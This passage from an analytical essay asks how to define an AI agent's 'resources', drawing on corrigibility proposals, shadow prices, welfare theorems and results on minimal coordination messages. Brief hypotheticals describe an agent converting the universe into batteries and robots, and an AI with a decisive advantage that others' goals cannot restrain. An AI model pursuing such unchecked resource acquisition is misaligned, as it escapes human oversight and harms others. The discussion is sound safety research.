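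Their next example is a chef who wants only his restaurant's long-term success. A customer orders a cake. The chef doesn't know what later customers will order, so he should avoid wasting ingredients or damaging tools that a wide range of dishes might require. He also works alongside other chefs, so if he uses some eggs, he should put the rest where the others will look for them or say where he left them.

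Many tasks in the restaurant require clean plates, empty counter space and money. A chef who cared only about his cake would have reason to grab all three early. A chef who bakes the cake for the sake of the restaurant has reason to leave them for his colleagues, and even to wipe down a counter if that's easier for him than for them. The same resources matter to both chefs, but the second tries to keep them available.

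We can read this as another definition of a resource, as something that subgoals are constrained not to use up or spoil, whatever the final goal. Wentworth and Lorell hope that the same constraints recur across many final goals. If they do, an agent that respected them would mostly avoid interfering with others, even without knowing their goals. Wentworth and Lorell connect this with *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, and suggest building an AI with no final goal, only goals like the second chef's.

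The workshop gives a rough idea of what recurrence would look like. Suppose the owner divides each of three plans between two workers.

| Plan | Worker making | Has to leave the other worker |
|---|---|---|
| 5 chairs, 5 flags | chairs | 5 energy, 5 paint |
| | flags | 5 energy, 10 timber |
| 5 chairs, 5 heat | chairs | 5 energy |
| | heat | 5 energy, 10 timber |
| 5 heat, 5 flags | heat | 5 energy, 5 paint |
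| | flags | 5 energy |

Energy appears in all six constraints, while timber and paint appear in two each, so energy is the clearest resource. Similarly, in the restaurant, every chef needs counter space but few need cocoa. However, the result depends on the plans we chose. An owner who wants only chairs can give the whole job to one worker, and then no constraint protects energy or anything else.

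Constraints can recur only if goals have something in common. In *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, the pseudonymous writer tailcalled (2022) explains why goals need not. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, every algorithm does equally well averaged over all possible tasks. For example, any test that rewards correct arithmetic is offset by a conceivable test that penalizes it. Likewise, for every goal that clean plates would help achieve, we can invent one that they would hinder. Some methods are useful in general only because the tasks that actually arise share subtasks.

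A commenter replied to tailcalled that playing Go and factoring large numbers have no subgoals in common, yet an algorithm that favours simple hypotheses would do well at both. He concluded that simplicity is more basic than shared subtasks. tailcalled answered that people use largely separate algorithms for the two tasks, as the theory predicts, and that both tasks need computing power. That answer supports Wentworth and Lorell a little, because it means that even two very different tasks compete for a resource. But the need for computing power depends on the tasks and the machines that perform them, so an analyst would have to know which tasks agents are likely to have.

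She would also have to decide whose goals count. One reader of the restaurant essay remarked that the chefs' constraints do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches.

### Batteries, adversaries and manipulation

Max Harms, who has written about formal definitions of corrigibility, predicted that an agent of this kind would be fairly easy to build and would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Most plans can use these, so an agent whose only goal is to serve plans in general might produce nothing else. Harms also pointed out that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and he saw no reason why the agent would respect others with different aims.

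Wentworth replied that he expects convergence mainly in the constraints, and that Harms was looking for it in the wrong place. Turning everything into batteries would interfere with many other plans, so the constraints would forbid it. The agent might still build batteries on a large scale, but in a way that left other plans intact and made the batteries easy to use in those plans.

This persuaded Harms that the idea was worth exploring. He described two ways to stop a subgoal from harming the plan it serves. An agent can check each action against its final goal, or it can restrict itself to local, reversible changes that rarely do harm. Checking takes a great deal of work when the agent pursues many subgoals at once, and is impossible if it has no final goal. Wentworth agreed with this description. Harms still doubted that the restrictions would work, because constraints tend either to have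 loopholes or to paralyse the agent. A corrigible agent can avoid paralysis by asking the person in charge, but Wentworth and Lorell's agent may not have one. Wentworth replied that he didn't particularly expect hard constraints, and that the agent might instead respect a division of property rights that many goals converge on. Another commenter suggested that the constraints might take the form of prices.

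The constraints can also conflict with the goal that produced them. One commenter imagined a head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation. The closure stops the other chefs from cooking and earning money, so an agent that never spoiled anyone's subgoals would not renovate, even if doing so would help the restaurant in the long run.

In the same discussion, tailcalled argued that the idea fails in law enforcement and war. Someone with an enemy has to make every subgoal robust against interference, which gives her reason to hide her plans and seize supplies before the enemy can. Weapons such as bombs also destroy whatever is nearby. Another participant, however, expected even someone fighting an adversary to avoid plans with many side effects. The history of warfare seems to support tailcalled. Both sides in a war still need ammunition and fuel, but each has reason to deny them to the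 other. The two sides may therefore still share a list of resources, even though the constraints protecting those resources no longer hold.

The constraints may also fail when one agent has a decisive advantage over all the others. Another commenter objected that the other agents' goals can't restrain such an agent.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that these notions have precise definitions, or at least ones that would help with alignment. We ordinarily distinguish good advice from manipulation by asking whether a decision came from the person's own free will. Byrnes thinks this picture wrongly treats the will as uncaused. An AI that understood people well would see their desires as the result of many influences, including its own. He groups Wentworth and Lorell's proposal with attempts to limit an AI's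 impact, and objects that these can't separate advice from manipulation, because even a plain fact can change what someone is trying to do.

In a comment on the essay, Wentworth argued that a precise notion probably exists. He reasoned that a general intelligence solves a problem by splitting it into subproblems, and would fail if the process working on one subproblem could take over the others. It must have some way to prevent this, and there may be one natural way that many minds would discover. Wentworth called the argument frustratingly non-constructive. Byrnes replied that in people the larger goal simply stays in the back of the mind. For example, someone drying a wet sweater for an evening out won't shrink it in a hot dryer, because she still wants to look nice. Wentworth answered that people often get absorbed in a subgoal and forget its purpose.

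Most of Byrnes's case is about goals that other people can change, which matters much more for corrigibility than for clean plates. We can count plates without a theory of free will, but his objection to treating agents as free to choose applies in principle to any definition based on options, since a system's workings may determine its choice in advance. An analyst who doesn't know those workings can reasonably ask what the system could do, but the options she lists will partly reflect her ignorance.

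### What would count as a formal result

Wentworth and Lorell list the steps they think would turn the idea into a theory. A researcher would choose a class of optimization problems and a way to break them into subproblems, check with examples that the constraints appear, and write them out explicitly. She would repeat this for other classes, look for a common pattern, and try to show that it is the only right one. They also propose an experiment in which a system is trained to work with many copies of itself, or with other systems, on a wide range of shared goals to see what happens.

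A theorem would have to say which goals it covers. Let $G$ be a set of final goals, and let $C$ be a set of permitted ways to solve subproblems. Write $V_g^*$ for the best value that goal $g$ can reach, and $V_g(x_i)$ for the best value still within reach after the agent solves subproblem $i$ in way $x_i$. The constraints would protect other subgoals if

$$V_g^* - V_g(x_i) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } g \in G,\ \text{every } i \text{ and every } x_i \in C,$$

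where $\varepsilon$ is a small permitted loss. $C$ would also have to include at least one solution to every subproblem, or the agent would be paralysed. And it should forbid no more than necessary. A rule against wasting anything would protect the workshop's plans, but it would protect paint even if no goal in $G$ involved flags. With the weakest adequate constraints, the resources would be the things that the constraints protect. The interesting discovery would be that $C$ stays much the same as $G$ grows to include very different goals.

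An earlier proposal shows how much depends on $G$. Krakovna and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward an agent for remaining able to do other tasks later. Each task $i$ is to reach a particular state. As *Be Considerate* (2021) writes the extra reward for a state $s$ in which the agent can still act, it is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta(1-\gamma)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s),$$

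where $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, $V_i^*(s)$ is how well an optimal agent could do at it from $s$, and $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter compared with the present one. Krakovna and colleagues make every state equally likely to be the target. If we do the same with the workshop's bundles and ignore discounting, the extra reward depends only on the share of bundles still within reach. The agent should therefore be more careful with energy than with paint, or the other way round if we record three colours of flag.

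No one seems to have proved since 2025 that the same constraints recur across final goals. *Natural Latents* proves that observers can share summaries, but its theorems don't involve goals or actions. Two 2025 papers pursue corrigibility by redesigning the agent's goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks safety above task performance, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh it, and *Corrigibility Transformation* shows how to turn a given goal into one that accepts updates. Neither identifies which parts of an unfamiliar environment other plans will need. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) finds that technical research has focused on when instrumental goals emerge and how to manage them, leaving the question of what kind of thing they are "largely unexamined".

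## Defining resources by their prices

When the chef in Wentworth and Lorell's restaurant example uses eggs, he should consider how much his colleagues need them. If the kitchen were a market, he could judge this from the price. Commenting on the essay, Steven Byrnes suggested that even an AI with nobody to trade with might plan using prices.

Byrnes imagined an AI in sole control of a large economy, but not intelligent enough to plan every robot's movements together. It could run a market inside its own software, with prices for iron ore, hours of robot time and everything else it uses. It would go through its decisions one at a time, look for changes that made a profit at the current prices, update the prices and start again. Similarly, if a couch takes up 4 of a warehouse's 4,000 square metres, a firm can charge 0.1% of the warehouse's upkeep to that couch. Byrnes said firms very rarely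 do this, although it leads to much better decisions. He also guessed that a theorem connects the best way to allocate resources with a system of prices.

This suggests defining a resource as any input that has a positive price when an agent's plan is optimal. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, proposed using trade and prices to organize large software systems. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, describe learning agents whose actions come from a market among smaller agents inside them. Their algorithm divides the state of the world into several "goods", which lets the smaller agents specialize. An analyst would have to identify such goods before pricing anything, just as she had to find the regions in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model.

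The definition only requires that prices exist, and for a large class of problems, an optimal plan has prices even if nobody calculates them. This matters because much real planning happens without internal prices. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen points out that a cleaning contractor doesn't hold an auction among its janitors to set their schedules.

### Getting prices from a plan

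At the end of the 1930s, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had to work out how a factory could combine its resources to produce as much as possible. According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, he solved the problem by inventing what we now call linear programming, a technique for maximizing a weighted sum of quantities when the limits on them are also weighted sums. The calculations also produced a *shadow price* for each input, which is how much the best achievable value rises when one more unit of that input is available.

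Suppose the workshop owner values a chair at 5, a unit of heat at 1 and a flag at 3. She has 10 units of energy, 12 of timber and 5 of paint. If we ignore for now that she can't make half a chair, her problem is to choose non-negative amounts that

$$\text{maximize } 5c + h + 3f \quad \text{subject to} \quad c+h+f \le 10,\quad 2c \le 12,\quad f \le 5.$$

Multiply the energy limit by 3 and add the timber limit. The result is

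$$5c + 3h + 3f \le 42.$$

Her plan is worth $5c + h + 3f$, which is at most the left-hand side, so no plan is worth more than 42. Six chairs and four flags are worth exactly 42, so that plan is optimal. The multipliers in this proof are the shadow prices: 3 for energy, 1 for timber and 0 for paint, whose limit the proof doesn't use.

The same method works for any linear programme. Let $x$ be the amounts of the products, $v$ their values, $b$ the stocks of inputs, and $A$ the table of how much of each input each product requires. The original problem and its *dual*, the problem of finding the prices $y$, are

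$$\max_{x \ge 0}\; v \cdot x \;\text{ subject to } Ax \le b, \qquad\qquad \min_{y \ge 0}\; b \cdot y \;\text{ subject to } A^{\top} y \ge v.$$

We can think of the dual as the problem of someone who wants to buy the owner's whole stock as cheaply as possible. The owner will sell only if the inputs for each product fetch at least as much as the product is worth to her. For any plan and any prices that meet these conditions,

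$$v \cdot x \;\le\; y \cdot Ax \;\le\; y \cdot b,$$

so a plan is never worth more than the buyer's offer. The duality theorem adds that if there is an optimal plan, its value equals the lowest acceptable offer.

For the two to be equal, any input that the plan doesn't use up must have a price of zero. The owner has one unit of paint left over, so the price of paint is zero. She also can't make anything whose inputs cost more than it is worth. A unit of heat uses energy priced at 3 but is worth only 1, so she makes no heat.

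She can't work out the whole plan from the prices alone. Chairs and flags both break even, so someone who saw only the prices would have no reason to prefer six chairs and four flags to five of each. Making five of each would waste two units of timber and be worth only 40.

The American economist Tjalling Koopmans, who shared the 1975 Nobel prize with Kantorovich, developed similar models independently. In his prize lecture, Koopmans (1975) describes shadow prices as derivatives, which measure how fast the best result changes as a stock changes. They are therefore reliable only for small changes. An eleventh unit of energy would be worth 3 to the owner because she could make a fifth flag. She would then be out of paint as well as timber, so a twelfth unit could only make heat and would be worth 1.

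Kantorovich called these numbers "resolving multipliers" in 1939 and "objectively determined valuations" in 1959. The second name is a little misleading here. The valuations are objective in that anyone can calculate them from the problem, but the problem includes $v$, the values of the products. *L. V. Kantorovich* (Gardner 1990) refers to Koopmans's "doctrine of the price implications of optimality", and what is optimal depends on the goal.

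### Four sets of values

We can now solve the workshop for four sets of values. The last owner also has more energy.

| Value of chair, heat, flag | Energy in stock | Best plan | Price of energy | Price of timber | Price of paint | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 3 | 10 | 6 chairs, 4 flags | 3 | 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 1, 0.5, 4 | 10 | 5 chairs, 5 flags | 1 | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 10 | 10 heat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
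| 5, 0, 3 | 100 | 6 chairs, 5 flags | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 45 |

In each row, the value of the plan is the sum of each stock multiplied by its price. For the second owner, ten units of energy at a price of 1 and five units of paint at a price of 3 give a value of 25.

Prices can also rank trade-offs, such as the neighbour's offer of two units of paint for one of energy. The first owner would lose 3 and the third would lose 1, because paint is worth nothing to either of them. The second owner would gain 5 by giving up energy worth 1 for paint worth 6. These predictions are exact here, and we can also use them to work out that only the second owner would accept the trade.

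Measuring timber in half-units would halve its price but leave it positive. Counting bundles is more sensitive to the choice of units, since using larger tins could move paint ahead of energy in the ranking.

The structure of the workshop determines which inputs can limit a plan. If the owner had twenty units of paint, she would always run out of energy first, so paint would have a price of zero whatever she wanted. An analyst could establish this without knowing her goals. Energy, timber and paint can each be the limiting input for some owner when the stocks are at their original levels.

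Goals determine which inputs limit the plan, and by how much. Extra paint is worth nothing to the first owner, but paint accounts for 15 of the second owner's 25. Energy has a positive price for all three owners who have only ten units, so it is the closest to a convergent resource in this example. Ten units are too few for any owner who values heat, because she can always turn more energy into heat. They are also too few for any owner who values both chairs and flags, because using up the timber and paint would take eleven. But energy has a price of zero for an owner who wants only chairs or only flags.

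The fourth owner has so much energy that more would be no use to her. If she had only ten units, her prices would be the same as the first owner's. But an owner who wanted heat would put a positive price on energy even if she had 100 units. So we can't tell whether an input is abundant just from how much of it there is.

A discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety* applies this to an AI that wants to find prime numbers and is better than humans at every task. Suppose computing power limits it. It could use each extra chip either to find more primes or to control a robot that maintains its servers. It may prefer to use the chip for primes and give humans something in return for doing the maintenance, perhaps a vaccine it can produce with very few resources. If robot bodies were the limiting input instead, the AI would have more reason to seek those. The discussion leaves open which resource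 would limit such an AI in practice.

An input can be necessary even if its price is zero. The fourth owner would lose nothing if one unit of energy disappeared, but she couldn't make anything if all 100 did. If she had exactly eleven units, she would lose 3 by giving one up but gain nothing from a twelfth. We should then expect her to guard her energy without trying to get more. A definition based on the value of one more unit would miss this, which matters if we want to predict what an agent will defend as well as what it will acquire.

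### A positive price for most objectives

Each of these prices depends on the owner's *objective*, the set of values the owner is trying to maximize. Requiring a positive price for every possible objective would exclude even energy, because some owners want only chairs, while requiring it for at least one would include everything that could ever limit a plan. The obvious compromise is to call an input a resource if it has a positive price for *most* objectives.

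Suppose the values of a chair, a unit of heat and a flag are independent random positive numbers from the same distribution, and no two are equal. Energy then always has a positive price. Timber has a positive price only if chairs are the most valuable product, and paint only if flags are, so each has a positive price for one owner in three. By this definition, energy is a resource in the workshop, but timber and paint are not.

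This result needs less information about goals than the choice between the blocker and the dial did. Only the order of the three values matters, so we don't need to know whether owners are easy or hard to please. But we have to assume that each product is equally likely to come first. If flags are worth anything from 0 to 10, and chairs and heat are worth anything from 0 to 1, with all values in each range equally likely, then flags come first for 93% of owners, which makes paint a resource too.

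The answer also depends on how we describe the products. If we count flags of three colours as separate products, each with its own random value, there are five products instead of three. A flag of some colour is then the most valuable product for three owners in five, so paint has a positive price for most objectives.

So far we have also assumed that the tenth flag is worth as much to the owner as the first, and that more of a product is never worse. She might instead have a random utility for each complete bundle, as in the vote on whether to give up energy or paint. An eleventh unit of energy would increase the number of possible bundles from 231 to 273. If her favourite is equally likely to be any of the 273, the extra unit helps her only when her favourite is one of the 42 new bundles, which happens about 15% of the time, whereas under the earlier assumptions extra energy was useful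 to every owner.

A defender could reply that hardly anyone wants exactly three chairs, two flags and one unit of heat. This is probably true of people, and perhaps of many AI systems, but it is another assumption about goals.

Averaging the prices instead of counting how many are positive wouldn't help. Doubling all of an owner's values doubles her prices without changing any of her choices. To average prices across owners, we would have to decide how much one owner's chair counts compared with another's, as well as how common each kind of owner is.

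### Several agents with different goals

A lone planner's shadow prices come from a single objective, but when several agents trade, the prices depend on all their goals and on what each agent owns. Another commenter told Byrnes that the theorem he had guessed at does exist, and connected it with duality and the two *welfare theorems* of economics. These theorems concern *competitive equilibrium*, in which everyone buys the best bundle they can afford at the market prices, every firm maximizes its profit, and supply matches demand.

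By the first welfare theorem, a competitive equilibrium is efficient if everyone takes prices as given, could always be made better off by some small change to their bundle, and doesn't care what others consume. Suppose some other allocation would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Her new bundle must cost more than she has, or she would already have bought it. Everyone else's must cost at least as much as their present one, because otherwise they could have bought something better with the difference. In total, the new allocation would cost more than everyone's combined wealth. But at these prices, nothing the economy can produce is worth more than that, so the new allocation is impossible.

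The second theorem goes from allocations to prices. Under suitable conditions, any efficient allocation can be a competitive equilibrium if we first redistribute what people own. The main condition is *convexity*. For production, this means that if two plans are possible, so is any mixture of them, such as half of each. For preferences, it means that if someone likes two bundles at least as much as a third, she also likes any mixture of the two at least as much as the third. A flat boundary then separates what the economy can produce from what everyone would prefer to the given allocation, much as one separated two sets of lotteries in Tarsney's proof. The slope of this boundary gives the prices.

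An economy usually has many efficient allocations, and prices can differ between them. Suppose one person wants only heat and another wants only flags. If the first owns everything in the workshop, energy has a positive price and paint is free. If the second owns everything, paint has a positive price and energy is free, because she has more energy than she can use. The workshop and both people's goals are the same in each case, so an analyst who knew everything about them still couldn't tell which input would be expensive.

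*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Szentes, 2024) applies the first welfare theorem to an economy in which machines produce new machines. The resulting allocation would be efficient even if the machines were badly misaligned with one another, provided that humans could precisely understand and predict every AI system. This is a strong condition, and even if it held, prices would reflect what the machines wanted. A high price for steel, for example, would be evidence about the machines' goals as well as about steel.

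Before calculating any prices, whoever sets up the model also has to decide who counts as an agent. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) argues that the first theorem relies on a sharp division between autonomous agents, whose welfare counts, and everything else, which is instrumental. AI systems may not fit this division, since some could be tools and others could act for people or pursue strategies of their own. If a robot is a tool, an hour of its time is an input with a price, but if it is an agent, its own demands help determine the prices of other things.

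### Chairs come in whole numbers

Byrnes's correspondent listed two assumptions: that people never prefer less of a good to more, and that their demand for it doesn't depend on who else has it. He left out convexity, which fails when goods come in whole units. The owner may be able to make six chairs or seven, but she may not be able to make six and a half.

The four plans in the table happen to consist of whole products, so their prices work anyway. If the first owner had 13 units of timber instead of 12 and could make fractions of a product, she would make 6.5 chairs and 3.5 flags, worth 43. But she can make only whole products, so her best plan would still be six chairs and four flags, worth 42, with one unit of timber and one of paint left over.

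No prices support this plan. The leftover timber and paint would have to be free. Chairs and flags would then both have to break even, but chairs would do so only if energy cost 5, and flags only if it cost 3. A market inside the owner's planning software would therefore never settle on prices, although her problem is small and has a single best solution.

The shadow price of timber from the fractional problem also does not give the correct effect of small changes. The price is 1, but the thirteenth unit of timber adds nothing and the fourteenth adds 2, because the owner can then replace a flag with a seventh chair. Whether timber is a resource for her therefore depends on whether we offer her one unit at a time or two.

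This matters less when the quantities are large. If we multiply the original stocks by 100 and then add a single unit of timber, the fractional plan is worth 4,201 and the best whole-number plan is worth 4,200. Prices are therefore more useful for energy or ore, which agents use in large amounts, than for a unique site or the only copy of a password.

### Goods that depend on other people

Byrnes's correspondent asked about goods that people want only if others have them, and gave the example of two social media platforms, A and B, each of which is worth more when more people use it. A planner who wants everyone on the same platform can make A much more expensive so that everyone moves to B, or do the opposite. Either set of prices works, so the prices reflect the planner's choice rather than any difference between the platforms.

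The market can also settle on the worse platform. Suppose there are ten people and two platforms. Platform A gives each user 2 units of value for every user on it, while B gives 1. If everyone is on B, each person gets 10. Anyone who moved alone to A would get only 2, so at equal prices nobody moves. If they all moved together, each would get 20. The first welfare theorem doesn't apply, because each person's choice of platform affects everyone else.

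Byrnes argued that such side effects wouldn't be a problem for a lone AI, because it could give everything a price in its own calculations. It could create allowances for polluting the air, for example, and charge its own factories for using them. His correspondent suggested treating clean air as a good with a positive price, rather than pollution as one with a negative price. Either way, something that no factory used to pay for becomes a scarce input.

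But pricing every side effect wouldn't lead the AI to the better platform if it considered one change at a time, as in Byrnes's proposal. With everyone on B, the total value is 100. Moving one person to A reduces it to 83, counting the effect on everyone. The total doesn't rise above 100 until seven people have moved, and it reaches 200 when all ten have. To find the better plan, the AI would have to consider moving many people together, but it was supposed to use prices because it couldn't consider everything together.

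The exchange also included a case in which there may be no stable price. A rich person buys a Gucci handbag, and a poorer person buys one to look rich. The rich person no longer finds the bag exclusive and gets rid of hers, so the poorer person no longer wants his either. Once nobody has one, the rich person wants one again. The example assumes that the shop will sell a bag to anyone at a price both can afford. If there were only one bag, its price could rise above what the poorer person would pay, and the cycle would stop.

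Even an ordinary market in which people care only about their own goods can have several equilibria, so an analyst who knew everyone's goals and possessions might still be unable to work out the prices. Byrnes's correspondent thought that there would be exactly one equilibrium price if people's demands were independent, but that claim is too strong.

Some effects may be too hard to price. Another participant gave the example of an AI whose actions affect its reputation among humans, whose responses to the AI are complex and chaotic. Such an AI might do better to be cautious by default and consider exceptions one at a time. Its internal market would then have no price for people's trust, even if nearly all its plans depended on that trust.

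## The smallest message that lets agents coordinate

Prices would help an AI with an internal market because they are short messages. A process that buys iron ore needs the ore's price, but not information about who else wants the ore or why. Economists have studied how short the messages between agents can be while still letting them allocate goods efficiently, and whether anything shorter than prices would work. If the answer depended only on which goods exist, an analyst could look for the resources in an unfamiliar environment by working out the smallest message its inhabitants need.

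### Finding an allocation and checking one

Segal's *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* starts with a single object that should go to whichever of two agents, here called Ann and Ben, values it more. Each privately knows their own valuation, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and either may have the object if the valuations are equal. If both announce their valuations, they need four bits in total, because a number from 0 to 3 takes two bits. If Ann announces hers and Ben then decides who gets the object, they need only three. An auction with a rising price takes between one and three bits, depending on when somebody drops out.

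Two bits are enough to decide who gets the object. Ann says only whether her valuation is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), and Ben then decides. If she says "low", he gives her the object only if his own valuation is 0. If she says "high", he keeps it only if his valuation is 3. The object always goes to someone who values it at least as much as the other does, even though Ben never learns Ann's exact valuation.

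To show that no procedure can do better in the worst case, Segal considers an easier task. An oracle who knows both valuations publicly announces, for example, "Ben should have the object, and the price is 2." Ben accepts if the object is worth at least 2 to him, and Ann accepts if it is worth at most 2 to her. If both accept, an outsider who knows neither valuation can be sure that Ben should have it. The oracle has *verified* the allocation, whereas Ann and Ben had to *find* one. Finding an allocation takes at least as many bits as verifying it, because the oracle could announce their whole conversation and let each of them confirm their own part.

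Any announcement that verifies an allocation to Ben implies a price. Ann would accept the announcement at some valuations, and Ben would accept it at some of his. Each decides without knowing the other's valuation, so any of hers can occur with any of his, and none of hers may be higher than any of his. Some number therefore separates the two groups and could serve as the price. If Ann and Ben both value the object at 2, that number has to be 2. The same goes for 0, 1 and 3, so the oracle needs at least four different announcements, which take two bits to tell apart. If valuations could be any real number between 0 and 1, the announcement would have to contain a real number.

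Finding an allocation can be much harder than verifying one. Agents could always try possible announcements until they found one that everybody accepted, but with two agents and 20-bit announcements this could take about two million bits of communication. Segal reports that the gap is exponential for some problems. The results below count only the numbers in the final announcement, not the work of reaching it.

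### Hurwicz's question

Hurwicz wanted to compare markets, central planning and systems that nobody had yet tried, following up Friedrich Hayek's argument that prices economize on knowledge. He treated each of them as a *mechanism*, a procedure in which agents exchange messages and an outcome rule turns the final message into an allocation. Agent $i$ privately knows its own part of the environment, $e_i$, which includes what it owns and what it prefers. In the version that Mount and Reiter use, $\mu_i(e_i)$ is the set of messages that agent $i$ would accept, and the mechanism can stop at any message in

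$$\mu(e) = \mu_1(e_1) \cap \mu_2(e_2) \cap \dots \cap \mu_n(e_n).$$

Marschak (2006), in *Organization Structure*, describes an announcer who reads out messages until every agent accepts one. Every environment must have at least one message that all agents accept, and the outcome rule $h$ must turn every such message into an allocation that meets the chosen standard, such as efficiency. The mechanism *preserves privacy* because each agent's answer depends only on the message and on what that agent knows about itself. In the extreme case, the agents report everything they know to a central planner, and the message is a complete description of the environment $e$. Hurwicz asked how much smaller the message could be.

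Privacy can increase the number of different messages that agents need. Mount and Reiter give a small table that we can read as a story about two towns, which should build a bridge only if both want it. Two messages aren't enough, even though there are only two outcomes. Suppose a single message, "no bridge", covered every case in which the towns shouldn't build. A town that wants the bridge would have to accept this message, because it knows only its own preference and the other town might not want the bridge. Both towns would therefore accept "no bridge" even when both wanted one. They need three messages, such as "build", "the first town objects" and "only the second town objects".

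### What a market has to announce

When messages consist of real numbers, the usual measure of their size is the *message dimension*, which is how many independent numbers they must contain. Suppose $n$ agents trade $l$ divisible goods. The final message of a market consists of prices and trades. Only relative prices matter, so we can set the price of one good to 1 and announce the other $l-1$. Each agent has to pay for what it buys with what it sells, so once we know its trades in $l-1$ goods, we can work out its trade in the last one. Whatever the first $n-1$ agents buy or sell, the last agent must supply or take, so we needn't announce its trades at all. The total is

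$$\underbrace{(l-1)}_{\text{prices}} + \underbrace{(n-1)(l-1)}_{\text{trades}} = n(l-1).$$

This agrees with Mount and Reiter, who find $l-1$ dimensions for the prices and $(n-1)(l-1)$ for the trades.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben each own one chair, one unit of heat and one flag, and can trade fractions of them. Ann always spends 50% of her wealth on chairs, 30% on heat and 20% on flags. Ben spends 30%, 10% and 60% on the same goods. Economists call such preferences *Cobb–Douglas*. If heat costs 1, supply matches demand when chairs and flags cost 2 each. At these prices, each person's belongings are worth 5, so Ann ends up with 1.25 chairs, 1.5 units of heat and half a flag.

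The message consists of four numbers, which are the two prices and Ann's trades in chairs and flags (she buys a quarter of a chair and sells half a flag). These determine the remaining trades. Ann spends ½ on chairs and earns 1 from flags, so she must be buying half a unit of heat, and Ben's trades are the reverse of hers. If their preferences were more complicated, describing them fully might take infinitely many numbers, but the market would still need only four as long as the preferences were convex.

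### Why fewer numbers won't do

The welfare theorems imply that prices are sufficient here, but they don't rule out a smaller message. Mount and Reiter prove that a mechanism needs a message space at least as large as the market's if it preserves privacy, reaches efficient allocations in all convex exchange economies, and meets some continuity conditions. Hurwicz independently proved a version of this result, published in 1977. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends it to convex economies with production.

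The proof resembles the argument about the single object. Take two economies with the same starting stocks and Cobb–Douglas preferences, and suppose both could stop at the same message. Ann from the first economy would accept it, and so would Ben from the second. Since neither knows anything about the other, they would also accept it if paired with each other, and the outcome rule would prescribe the same trades as before. Those trades must be efficient for every such pairing. When everyone has some of every good, an allocation is efficient only if people agree on how many flags one more chair is worth, because otherwise they could both gain by trading further. Each Ann must therefore agree with both Bens, so the two Anns agree with each other, as do the two Bens. The two Anns also end up with the same bundle, and so do the two Bens. For a Cobb–Douglas consumer, the exchange rates at a known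 bundle determine how she divides her spending, so the two Anns must have the same preferences, and so must the two Bens.

So different economies in this family need different messages. Each agent's spending shares add up to 100%, so only $l-1$ of them can vary freely, and the whole economy has $n(l-1)$ free shares. Computer scientists independently developed the same technique, and call a family like this a *fooling set*. In the one-object problem, the four cases in which Ann and Ben have equal valuations form a fooling set.

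If everyone knew what everyone owned and that all preferences were Cobb–Douglas, the agents could announce their spending shares instead, which would take $n(l-1)$ numbers, as many as the market uses. The market's advantage is that its messages stay the same size when preferences can take any convex form.

Efficiency alone is too weak a requirement for the theorem because, as Segal points out, giving everything to one agent is efficient and takes no communication. Mount and Reiter exclude this case by requiring that the mechanism be able to reach any efficient allocation after a suitable redistribution of the goods.

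### Many numbers packed into one

The continuity conditions are needed because one real number can encode many. For example, alternating the digits of 0.25 and 0.71 gives 0.2751, from which anyone can recover both numbers. The same trick would compress the whole market message into a single number, so without a further condition, every mechanism of this kind could have dimension one.

Mount and Reiter therefore require that, near any environment, we can choose messages that change continuously as the environment changes. The digit trick fails this requirement. So does a more elaborate trick that uses the Peano curve, a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square. Each point in the square is described by two numbers, but a single number, the position along the curve, is enough to identify it. This trick fails because the encoding isn't continuous, even though the decoding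 is.

Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal suggest instead measuring the distance between two messages by how different their meanings are. In the digit code, 0.2999 stands for 0.29 and 0.99, while 0.3000 stands for 0.30 and 0. These nearly equal messages have very different meanings, so this measure reveals the extra number hidden in each message. It also lets a mechanism combine real numbers with discrete announcements such as "Ben gets the object", which strict continuity would forbid.

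With this definition, we can also use dimension to estimate how many bits a good approximation takes. If the exact message has dimension $d$, verifying an allocation to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. For Ann and Ben's four numbers and an error of one part in a thousand, that is roughly 40 bits.

### The only mechanism of its size

Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, asked whether any other mechanism could match the market's informational efficiency. An efficient mechanism that isn't a market is equivalent to a market that redistributes wealth first. Jordan shows that a mechanism can combine this redistribution with the choice of allocation without requiring extra information. The need to redistribute therefore doesn't by itself rule out a mechanism that matches the market.

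In his counterexample, every agent doubles the weight its preferences give to the first good, and then all trade in an ordinary market as if these were their real preferences. The result is also efficient for their real preferences, because the doubling changes everyone's exchange rates by the same factor. The message has the same dimension as before. If chairs are the first good, Ann sells 0.55 of a flag for 0.18 of a chair and 0.44 units of heat. When everyone traded on their real preferences, she sold only half a flag and got more of both. She still gains from trading here, but with other preferences someone can end up worse off than if they had not traded.

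Jordan calls a mechanism *noncoercive* if this never happens. He proves that the market is the only mechanism that preserves privacy, is efficient and noncoercive, satisfies certain regularity conditions, and has the smallest possible dimension. The regularity conditions are stronger than those for the minimum-size result, and he gives examples to show that they are needed. Mechanisms that differ only by a continuous relabelling count as the same, so a market could announce the logarithm of each price instead of the price itself without becoming a different mechanism.

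### Recovering the number of goods

We could define resources as the coordinates of the smallest message that lets agents reach an efficient allocation. This seems promising because the message contains what agents need to know to coordinate and omits everything else about them. The definition and the conclusions drawn from it here are an extrapolation from the work of these economists, none of whom used their results to define a resource.

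If the smallest message has dimension $d$, we can rearrange the formula to get

$$l = 1 + \frac{d}{n}.$$

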